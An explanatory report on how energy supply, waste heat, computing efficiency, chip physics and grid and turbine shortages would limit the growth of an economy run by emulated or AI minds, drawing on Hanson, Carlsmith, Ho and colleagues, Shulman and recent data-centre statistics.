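# Energy, heat and material limits on the growth of a digital-mind economy

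## What is a digital-mind economy, and why would physics limit its growth?

A digital-mind economy is one in which minds that run on computer hardware do nearly all of the work. Engineers could create such a mind by scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer, which would give an emulation, or "em". They could also build an AI system that matches a person's abilities without copying anyone's brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain so far, and AI that can match a person looks much closer. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that AI systems already prove long-open theorems and write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but judges that they are not yet close to doing everything a human worker can. Both kinds of mind need chips, electricity and cooling, so it matters little for the physics which arrives first.

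Digital minds matter economically because people can copy them. Today the number of workers limits growth. Factories can make machines quickly, but a firm that doubles its machines and keeps the same staff gains little, because nobody is there to run the extra ones. A textbook formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Output equals A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is the weight on capital, usually about one third. If K alone doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%. If K and L both double, output doubles. But people take some twenty years to raise and train, so L grows slowly however much anyone invests, and most growth has had to come from better machines. Binder adds that this is also why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since additional factories would have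 no staff.

A digital mind is a computer file, so once one copy has learned a job, anyone with enough hardware can run a thousand copies that know it equally well. Manual work would also need robot bodies, but factories can make those. Labour (L) can then grow as fast as capital (K), regardless of the size of the human population. Growth is still limited by the physical needs of each copy, which are a computer, power, cooling and space.

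### Hanson's forecast and Caplan's objection

The most detailed picture of such an economy is *The Age of Em* (2016) by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. It assumes that emulations, or "ems", become cheap, and uses standard economics and engineering to work out what follows. Wages fall to near the cost of renting the hardware. Most ems live in a few dense, hot cities of computing equipment, threaded with cooling pipes. The cities are dense because ems run fast. An em could run faster than a brain at a roughly proportional cost, and Hanson takes a thousand times human speed as typical. At that speed, a signal delay too short for a person to notice becomes an awkward pause, so two ems who want to meet in virtual reality have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other. The economy doubles about every month, and the era lasts a year or two before something else replaces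 it.

Hanson derives the monthly figure in two ways, from a historical trend and from an engineering estimate. In Hanson's talk on *The Age of Em*, the world economy doubles about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years or so under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about a month. Hanson gave an earlier version in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in a passage that Econlib (2008) reprinted. It put the jump at 60- to 250-fold and the new doubling time at a week to a month, though dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. For the engineering estimate, the book, as quoted in Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), says that today's factories and machine shops need one to three months to make a mass of machines similar in quality, variety and value to the ones they contain.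 Hanson expects further innovation to shorten this time.

Neither route is very reliable. The trend includes only two transitions. The machine-shop figure leaves out the mines, power stations and chip plants that supply the shop. Binder counts every supplying industry in the US accounts and finds that physical output would double roughly once a year. Hanson puts the chance that his book's analysis will usefully inform a given future situation at at least 30% if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming they do.

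Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's who admired the book, rejected the growth figure. In a June 2016 assessment on Econlib, he wrote that the world economy will never double in a year, much less in a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He argued that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Hanson has none. In the comments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for one bottleneck that no amount of technology could double in a year. Caplan later answered in *Explosive Growth Bet* that politics is such a bottleneck, because output cannot double in a year where builders wait a decade for permits.

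Caplan has a point that two transitions and a rule of thumb about machine shops do not establish a monthly doubling. But "never" is also a strong claim, and a list of bottlenecks without numbers does not establish it. A government that badly wanted growth could also waive permits, though it could not waive the limits set by heat and ore.

People still disagree about whether even much slower growth will happen. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives MacAskill's side the win if US output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth of 15% a year doubles output in five years, which is sixty times as long as Hanson's month. At these stakes, MacAskill's side breaks even if its probability of winning is one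 in five.

### Power, energy and doublings

Energy is measured in joules. Power is energy per unit of time, and one watt is one joule per second. At world scale, the convenient units are the exajoule (10¹⁸ joules) and the terawatt (10¹² watts). A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so 633 exajoules a year is 20 terawatts.

That is close to what humanity uses now. The usual measure is primary energy, which counts the energy in fuels before they are burned. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives 634 exajoules for 2023 and 655 for 2025, or 20.1 and 20.8 terawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a lower total for 2025, just over 600 exajoules or 19 terawatts, partly because it covers only commercially traded fuels (Our World in Data, *Energy mix*, 2026). Twenty terawatts is therefore a fair baseline. The two totals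 for 2025 differ by about an eighth of one doubling, which is too little to matter when the question is whether there is room for five doublings or fifteen.

A quantity that doubles n times grows by a factor of 2ⁿ. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by a little over a million. The number of doublings needed to grow by a factor of F is the base-2 logarithm of F, written n = log₂F.

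A quantity that starts at P₀ and grows continuously at rate g follows P(t) = P₀e^(gt), so it doubles every ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. An annual growth rate r converts to a continuous rate g = ln(1 + r), which is close to r when r is small. According to the IEA, world output grew by 3.1% in 2025 and energy use by 1.3%. At those rates, output would double in 23 years and energy use in 54. A quantity that doubles every month has a growth rate of g = 8.3 per year and becomes 4,096 times larger in twelve months.

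The table shows the power reached by repeatedly doubling the 20-terawatt baseline, and how long that would take at the 2025 growth rate of energy use, at one doubling a year, and at one doubling a month.

| Doublings of power | Factor | Power use | Time at 2025 growth | Time at one a year | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 TW | 54 years | 1 year | 1 month |
| 5 | 32 | 640 TW | 270 years | 5 years | 5 months |
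| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 TW | 540 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 million TW | 1,070 years | 20 years | 20 months |

Doublings of output, energy use and the number of minds are easy to confuse. At 2025 rates, output doubles more than twice for each doubling of energy use, because the world gets more value out of each joule every year. The number of digital minds could also double without any extra power if each mind needed half as much. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would allow about ten doublings of the number of minds at constant power.

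One sector's energy use can also double many times while the world total barely changes. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that data centres used 788 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 0.09 terawatts. Data centres could double their power use almost eight times before they drew 20 terawatts, and the world total would have doubled only once if all other use stayed the same. The next doubling of data centres' power use would add another 20 terawatts.

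### Why used energy ends as heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion warms its brakes, its tyres and the air, and lamplight warms the walls that absorb it. In a computer, electrical resistance turns the current's energy into heat, and practically none of that energy remains in the finished calculation. A computer that draws one kilowatt therefore heats a room just as a one-kilowatt heater would. A small amount of energy stays in other forms for a while, such as the chemical bonds of refined aluminium or light that escapes into space.

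Evans and Nam write that about two-thirds of primary energy is lost as waste heat before it does anything useful, mostly in engines and power stations. The remaining third also turns to heat after it has moved the car or run the computer. Solar panels and wind turbines deliver electricity without the earlier loss, so a fully electric world might get up to three times as much useful energy out of the same 20 terawatts. That would be about one and a half doublings, and an economy could make the change only once.

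Fans and water pipes take heat away from a chip, but they take it somewhere else on the same planet. The Earth sits in a vacuum and can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. The same goes for any machine in space. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate:

radiated power per unit area = σT⁴

Here T is the surface's temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The formula holds for an ideal black surface. Real surfaces radiate somewhat less, and they also absorb radiation from their surroundings. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm day, an ideal surface radiates 459 watts per square metre. At the boiling point of water, it radiates about 1,100 watts per square metre.

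Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, a surface needs to be only 19% hotter on the kelvin scale to shed twice the heat from the same area (2^(1/4) is 1.19). One doubling takes the surface from 300 kelvin to 357, or 84 °C, which is too hot for people but not for well-designed machines. Ten doublings take it to about 1,700 kelvin, well above the melting point of copper. An economy that keeps doubling its power use must therefore keep spreading its heat over more area or keep getting hotter, and on a planet of fixed size it can only get hotter.

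### Limits on speed and limits on size

Physical inputs can limit both how fast the economy grows and its maximum size. Limits on speed include the time machines take to make more machines, and the time a new power plant takes to generate as much energy as went into building it. Estimates of the top speed differ widely. Binder's annual doubling is at the slow end, while Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* allows for the amount of physical labour eventually doubling in days or weeks. Limits on size include the amount of heat the Earth can radiate at a tolerable temperature and the area of land that sunlight falls on.

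If a ceiling allows power use to grow by a factor of F, and each doubling takes a time D, growth reaches the ceiling after D × log₂F. Underestimating the ceiling by half therefore shortens the predicted growth period by only one doubling, which is a month at Hanson's pace, whereas underestimating D by half cuts the whole predicted period in half. Uncertainty about the ceiling thus matters little to the date at which growth must stop, while uncertainty about speed matters a great deal. The reverse is true for the final size of the economy.

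In Hanson's scenario, economic output doubles every month, in an era he expects to last a year or two. If power use kept pace, it would rise from 20 terawatts to about 82,000 within the first year, nearly half of all the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. Hanson does not assume that power use keeps pace, and gives the ems hardware that uses much less energy than a brain does at the same speed. How much further such savings would let the economy grow depends on engineering and physics. The question is how many times the economy could double before reaching physical limits, and how long that would take.

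## How much power does one digital mind need?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb uses. A computer that did the same work might draw much more than that, or even less. The answer depends on how much computing the mind takes and how efficient the hardware is:

power per mind = operations per second × joules per operation

Engineers can measure how many joules a computer uses per operation. Estimates of how many operations per second a digital mind needs differ by a factor of a million or more, mostly because people disagree about how closely a computer has to copy a brain.

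### How much computation matches a brain?

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many of these per second would be enough to do any task that a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. One method was to count what neurons do and convert the count into operations. Another was to scale up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina. A third used the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound. Carlsmith gives the first method the most weight because nobody knows how well the retina represents the rest of the brain.

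According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a human brain has 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, and neurons typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at baseline. If each signal requires one operation at each synapse it reaches, the total is roughly 5 × 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it requires 25 operations at each synapse, the top of the range rises to 10¹⁷.

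Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range for matching the human brain's performance on tasks. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures assume that the right software exists, and that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. The minimum could be lower, since a program might do the brain's work more efficiently than the brain does.

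An emulation has less freedom, because it has to reproduce how one particular brain works. In their 2008 Whole Brain Emulation roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail. If it is enough to model about 100 million groups of neurons, the computer needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Modelling the electrical pulses ("spikes") of every neuron and the state of every synapse takes about 10¹⁸. Dividing each neuron into some ten thousand compartments and recalculating the electrical state of each one 10,000 times a second takes 10²². Tracking the chemistry inside the compartments raises the figure to 10²⁵, and following the states and positions of protein complexes raises it to 10³⁰. The experts at the workshop behind the roadmap leaned towards something near the 10²² level.

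Much of the gap between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ comes from how the program is written. The roadmap's spiking model updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived. (It also lists ten operations per update, which would make the total 10¹⁹, not the 10¹⁸ it gives.) The rough count above includes only the signals that arrive, about one per synapse per second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this approach, called event-driven, could reduce the computation an emulation needs by a few orders of magnitude, although the saving shrinks in densely connected networks with high firing rates, and some detailed neuron models are hard to adapt to it.

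Seventeen years after the roadmap, the same authors still quote its range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ and call the requirement radically uncertain, because nobody knows which biological details matter. They also worked through two cases, one with very simple neurons and one with five compartments per neuron. In the more detailed case, emulating a human brain would take a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, whose original 100,000 chips could do about 10²⁰ operations a second. Even this case leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so the emulated person could not learn anything new.

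The Digital Twin Brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Its builders estimated the wiring from brain scans because no one has traced it, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. If each chip drew 300 watts, a typical figure, the cluster used at least 270 million joules for each simulated second, compared with 20 joules per second for a brain. This is a poor guide to what good hardware and software could do, but it shows that a real simulation can be far less efficient than a count of operations suggests.

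### From operations to watts

A good AI server in 2025 did about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on about 12 kilowatts, which works out to 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 0.4 picojoules, per operation. At that efficiency, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second would draw 400 watts.

Newer hardware uses less energy per operation. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, has its Vera Rubin generation in full production. The company rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips at 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which works out to 0.14 picojoules per operation when all of the site's power is counted.

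| Operations per second | What the computer does | Power per mind at 0.4 pJ | Minds on 20 TW | Power per mind at 0.14 pJ (2026) | Minds on 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Matches a brain's abilities | 400 W | 50 billion | 140 W | 140 billion |
| 10¹⁸ | Models every neuron's spikes | 400 kW | 50 million | 140 kW | 140 million |
| 10²² | Models electrical activity within each neuron | 4 GW | 5,000 | 1.4 GW | 14,000 |
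| 10²⁵ | Adds the cells' chemistry | 4 TW | 5 | 1.4 TW | 14 |

The columns for 20 terawatts show how many minds could run at human speed if all the energy humanity now uses reached the computers as electricity. One of Hanson's typical ems, running a thousand times faster, would draw about a thousand times the power.

If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation is right, a 2026 computer needs about seven times the power of a brain to match it. At the ends of the plausible range, 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same hardware would draw 1.4 watts or 14 kilowatts. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, a single mind would need more power than the 100-megawatt site uses.

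Power also depends heavily on the precision of the numbers used. NVIDIA's figures imply 0.6 picojoules per operation on 16-bit numbers, which Zanichelli and colleagues assume for emulations. At that precision, the emulation rows of the table would be more than four times as high, and higher than on the 2025 server. With 4-bit numbers, the energy per operation falls to 0.07 picojoules, which comes to 70 watts for a mind running at 10¹⁵ operations per second. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that 4 bits is in line with existing estimates of the precision of the brain's operations. So AI minds may well manage with short numbers, while equations for the voltage inside a neuron probably need longer ones.

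These are all peak ratings, and chips are often idle until data arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. This slows brain simulations badly because each neuron sends signals to thousands of others, many on different chips. A program that keeps the arithmetic units busy a third of the time could need up to three times the power in the table.

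Electricity costs limit which of these minds would be worth running. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US industrial price that Ho and colleagues use, a 140-watt mind costs 1.4 cents an hour. A 140-kilowatt mind costs $14 an hour, which could still be worthwhile for skilled work. A 1.4-gigawatt mind costs $140,000 an hour. On present hardware, a growing economy would therefore start with AI systems, or with emulations that leave out most of the biology, because emulations at the 10²² level would cost too much to run.

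For now, chips cost far more than the power to run them. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023, costs about $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. But an economy whose factories build more factories should make chips much cheaper, and energy would then be a larger share of the cost of a mind.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found a lower bound on the heat that a computer releases when it erases information. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The entropy of a cell with W possible states is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing one bit therefore lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2.

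Total entropy cannot fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the cell loses. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q/T must be at least k ln 2, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ because they omit the factor of ln 2, but this hardly matters for an order-of-magnitude estimate. An 8-bit operation on the 2026 hardware uses about 50 million times the limit for one bit. The operation erases more than one bit, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still very large. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that avoided erasure could in principle use less energy.

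Carlsmith's upper bound comes from the same formula. At body temperature the limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so 20 watts can power at most 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation that matters to the brain's work erases at least one bit, the brain performs at most that many of these operations a second. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, but does not consider the argument conclusive because it is not obvious that the brain's processing has to work this way.

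The roadmap's more detailed levels, from 10²² up, exceed this bound without contradicting it, because simulating a machine in detail can take far more computation than the machine performs. A computer that simulated a pocket calculator atom by atom would do trillions of operations for every sum the calculator worked out. Similarly, most of the arithmetic at the 10²² level might contribute nothing to the mind's abilities, but nobody yet knows which parts an emulation could safely drop.

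### How much better can ordinary chips get?

Almost all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated its maximum energy efficiency. Even at that maximum, its minimum energy use is far above the Landauer limit, for three reasons.

A transistor needs more energy than the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, to switch reliably. An energy barrier holds the transistor in its state, and if the barrier were as low as that limit, random thermal motion would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues estimate the minimum energy per switch at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or roughly 10 to 350 times the limit. Each operation also takes many switches. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, and the control circuits around it add more. Ho and colleagues allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

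Each signal also has to charge a wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. Shrinking the transistors shortens the wires, but the capacitance of each centimetre of wire (the charge it takes per volt) has stayed about the same since at least 2007. Lowering the voltage would save a great deal of energy, and Ho and colleagues consider values from 0.6 volts down to 0.1. Much below 0.1 volts, a transistor's on and off states become too similar to tell apart reliably.

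At the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, each switch uses about 60 times the Landauer limit and each operation takes 300 switches, for a total of 18,000 times the limit. The wires use about as much energy again. For their own estimate, Ho and colleagues drew many random values from each range instead of combining the midpoints. The results centre on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Each operation therefore uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 74,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit.

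They calculated that this was 207 times better than the H100, or 7.7 doublings, after adjusting for the H100's 16-bit numbers. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the gain within one standard deviation ranges from about 40 to 1,000 times, or five to ten doublings.

Repeating the comparison with the Rubin site gives a remaining gain of about 170 times at 8 bits, 180 at 16 bits and 340 at 4 bits. These are close to the 2023 figure even though the chips are three years newer, partly because the Rubin figures include the power of the whole site, while the H100 figure covers only the chip. A good part of the recent progress also came from switching to shorter numbers. At 16 bits, the H100 used 0.7 picojoules per operation, and the Rubin site uses 0.6. Gains from shorter numbers will soon run out, since there is little room below 4 bits.

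The number of operations computers perform per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, and has doubled about every 2.7 years since, according to studies cited by Ho and colleagues. At the slower pace, the remaining eight or so doublings would take a little over twenty years. Some recent measurements suggest faster improvement. NVIDIA cites a test by the cloud company CoreWeave in which Rubin systems running a language model did ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. But the newer chip's peak speed at low precision is only about 3.5 times higher, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, so most of the remaining gain must come from keeping the chips better supplied with data. Such gains bring the power a real mind needs closer to the figures in the table, but do not lower those figures.

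The effect on the population is simple to calculate. If P is the total power, C the operations per second that each mind takes and e the joules per operation, then the number of minds is

N = P / (C × e)

Each halving of the energy per operation, or of the operations a mind needs through better software, doubles the number of minds that the same power can run. If chips reached the energy floor for 4-bit numbers, a mind at 10¹⁵ operations a second would draw 0.2 watts, a hundredth of what a brain uses, and 20 terawatts could run 94 trillion of them. Emulations would still need far more power. At the floor for 16-bit numbers, an emulation at 10¹⁸ operations a second would draw 3.4 kilowatts, and one at 10²² would draw 34 megawatts.

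This limit applies only to CMOS chips. Ho and colleagues excluded analog circuits, optical links, carbon nanotubes, chips that compute inside their memory, and designs that recover the energy used in switching. Some of these might beat the limit, though none has yet displaced CMOS.

### Shulman's 50,000 minds per person

The researcher Carl Shulman assumes that hardware will eventually match the brain's efficiency. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he estimates that the Earth could then power about 50,000 digital minds for each living person.

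Shulman starts with the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and supposes that people capture 5% to 10% of it. That gives 10,000 to 20,000 terawatts, or 1.25 to 2.5 million watts for each of 8 billion people, which Shulman rounds down to a million. A million watts could run either 50,000 brain-equivalents at 20 watts each or 10,000 robots at 100 watts each, the power of a human body. Shulman mentions the two figures together, but running both would take two million watts per person, which only the upper part of the range can supply.

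A million watts for each of 8 billion people is 8,000 terawatts. That is 400 times the baseline, or 8.6 doublings of power, and Shulman thinks it is near the most that the Earth could sustain. It would power 400 trillion brain-equivalents. To estimate the value of their labour, Shulman supposes that each works every hour of the year at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans already exceed. That is $876,000 a year per mind, or about $44 billion of labour for every living person, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion. The estimate uses today's wages, which would fall with so many more workers, so it is a better guide to the amount of work than to its price.

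The 20-watt assumption is the weakest step in Shulman's estimate. It is based on the brain, which proves that matter can do this work on so little power, but not that engineers can build computers that do. It also leaves no power for cooling or for moving data around a building. On 2026 hardware, each person's million watts would run about 7,000 minds at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the 4-bit floor for ordinary chips, it would run 4.7 million, so Shulman's figure is conservative if Carlsmith's central estimate is correct. For emulations, the figure is far too optimistic at present. With 16-bit numbers, a million watts would run only one or two emulations at 10¹⁸ operations a second, and a single emulation at 10²² would use the shares of more than 6,000 people.

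## What limits the supply of electricity to computing today?

Computers now get far less than Shulman's million watts per person. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (0.055 terawatts), or about 7 watts for each living person. Evans and Nam's estimate for the same year is 788 terawatt-hours, about 1.6 times as high.

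The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* gives growth of 17% for the year, compared with 3% for electricity as a whole. At sites built for AI, use grew by 50%. Those rates would double data centres' electricity use in 4.4 years and the AI sites' use in 1.7. The IEA expects slower growth from here, with the total reaching 950 terawatt-hours in 2030 and the AI sites' use tripling over the same five years, partly because so many of the necessary parts are scarce. (Nachtrieb and Smith's long-run model, in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), has AI's demand growing at 15% a year.)

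Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports faster growth. Its overview *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that their power needs have roughly doubled every year, and that on this trend those in the US alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. The IEA projects that all the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, will use an average of 108 gigawatts that year. Part of the difference arises because capacity is always higher than average use, and the rest depends on how much the shortages slow growth.

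Computing capacity grows faster than the power it needs, because newer chips do more with each joule. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. These quarterly additions grew sixfold in 2023. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the power that each quarter's new chips need grows 1.8-fold a year and doubles every 14 months.

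The largest AI data center is now Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 megawatts in November, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. These figures cover the computers but not their cooling. About one estimate in five is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in spring 2028. Unless another site overtakes it, the doubling time would lengthen to about 16 months.

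Epoch AI also estimates that New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. Each H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the site has enough raw computing power to run about 700,000 minds at human speed, each using about 1.6 kilowatts.

None of this includes the energy used to make chips and buildings. Kolasi, in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, estimates that AI accounts for as much as 1.1% of world energy demand in 2026 when the supply chain is included, compared with 0.2% for its electricity alone. Kolasi counts industrial robots and self-driving cars as AI, so the figure is probably too high for data centres. But an economy that doubles its computers every year has to use the energy for manufacturing and construction before the new machines do any work.

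### Grid connections and power lines

A data centre takes one to three years to build, but the grid equipment that supplies it may take five to 15 years, according to Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026). Much of that time is spent waiting for permission to connect.

Before a new power plant or a very large customer joins a grid, the operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the plant or customer connected. If a line or substation would overload, the operator estimates the cost of an upgrade, and the developer decides whether to continue. A second study covers the design of the physical connection and provides another cost estimate. The two sides sign an agreement only after that study, and then the utility starts building. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median wait to connect a US power plant was less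 than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the studies and paperwork alone took a median of 34 months.

Most US operators handle connection requests in the order they arrive and charge little for them. Developers therefore file requests for projects that have no customers yet, or for one project in several places. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to restudy projects further back in the queue, because their studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. Speculative and duplicate requests also make the queues greatly overstate demand. In October 2025, data-centre requests on the main Texas grid totalled 143.5 gigawatts, although that grid has never supplied more than 85.9 gigawatts to all its customers. In Britain, the IET, an engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed data centres could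 need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand.

Long-distance lines take even longer to build because they cross many properties and jurisdictions, and a single refusal can hold up the whole route. When a line is full, the operator has to run an expensive plant near the customers while a cheaper one sits idle at the far end. Works in Progress puts the cost of this and similar inefficiencies in the United States at $11.5 billion in 2023, up 45% in a year.

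Political support does not always speed up decisions. The Information reports that while Pennsylvania's government and energy companies were promoting AI powered by natural gas, the regional grid operator failed to approve any of 12 proposals for handling growing demand.

### Turbines, transformers and neighbours

Developers who do not want to wait for the grid usually try to buy gas turbines, which also have a waiting list. Three companies dominate the market for large turbines. Jaffe (2026), who writes for the energy training company EUCI, reports that in August their backlogs were 116 gigawatts at GE Vernova, 69 at Siemens Energy and 35 at Mitsubishi. In one quarter, GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts and signed orders and reservations for 20. At that rate of shipping, it would take almost ten years to clear its backlog. At the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach by the third quarter of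 2026, it would take just under six.

Customers who reserve a GE Vernova gas turbine now can expect it in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The wait at Siemens Energy is three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 gigawatts of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, and more from 2028.

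Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). GE Vernova said in October 2025 that it did not yet see a reason to go beyond 20 gigawatts a year, according to Utility Dive. A turbine factory needs many years of orders to pay for itself, and its owners would lose a lot of money if the AI boom ended early. Siemens Energy now thinks high demand could last until 2035, which may make the whole industry more willing to expand (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

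Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the power plant, the lines and the data centre, are also in short supply. Buyers of the largest ones have typically waited two years or more. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer output by 50% by 2030, which is slow compared with the growth of AI sites that double their power every year.

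Data centre projects also face shortages of skilled workers and local campaigns that threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). Goldman Sachs has predicted that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will come online as planned.

### How developers get round the grid

The fastest way to power a new site has been to put generators next to it. When xAI's Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky notes that xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

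A data centre without a grid connection also needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA calculates that such a site has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. It expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that on-site gas will stay faster than a grid connection for large numbers of sites while turbines are so scarce.

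Batteries smooth out the power draw of AI servers, which can swing by more than half of its maximum within a second. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Most run down within a few hours, so they can power a site through an evening peak but not a windless week.

The cheapest way around limited grid capacity may be for data centres to use less power when demand peaks. Engineers size a grid for those few hours a year, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky writes that the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. That cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site cost $35 billion. If its equipment lasts five years, 22 hours of use are worth about $18 million, while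 generators would cost billions.

Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. The difficulty is partly technical, especially during training runs that need steady power, but the rules add to it. According to Works in Progress, most US grids give applicants little credit for offering to cover their own needs for short periods. Texas lets new power plants connect before the upgrades are finished if they agree to shut down when lines are full, and its queue moves faster than any other in the country.

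### Is power the binding constraint on AI?

An input is a binding constraint if more of anything else would not help. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that AI in the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and warned that the country's energy system was not ready for that growth after two decades of nearly flat demand. Prices on PJM, the largest US grid, support the warning. Suppliers there paid $2.2 billion for guaranteed capacity in one year's auction and $14.7 billion in the next.

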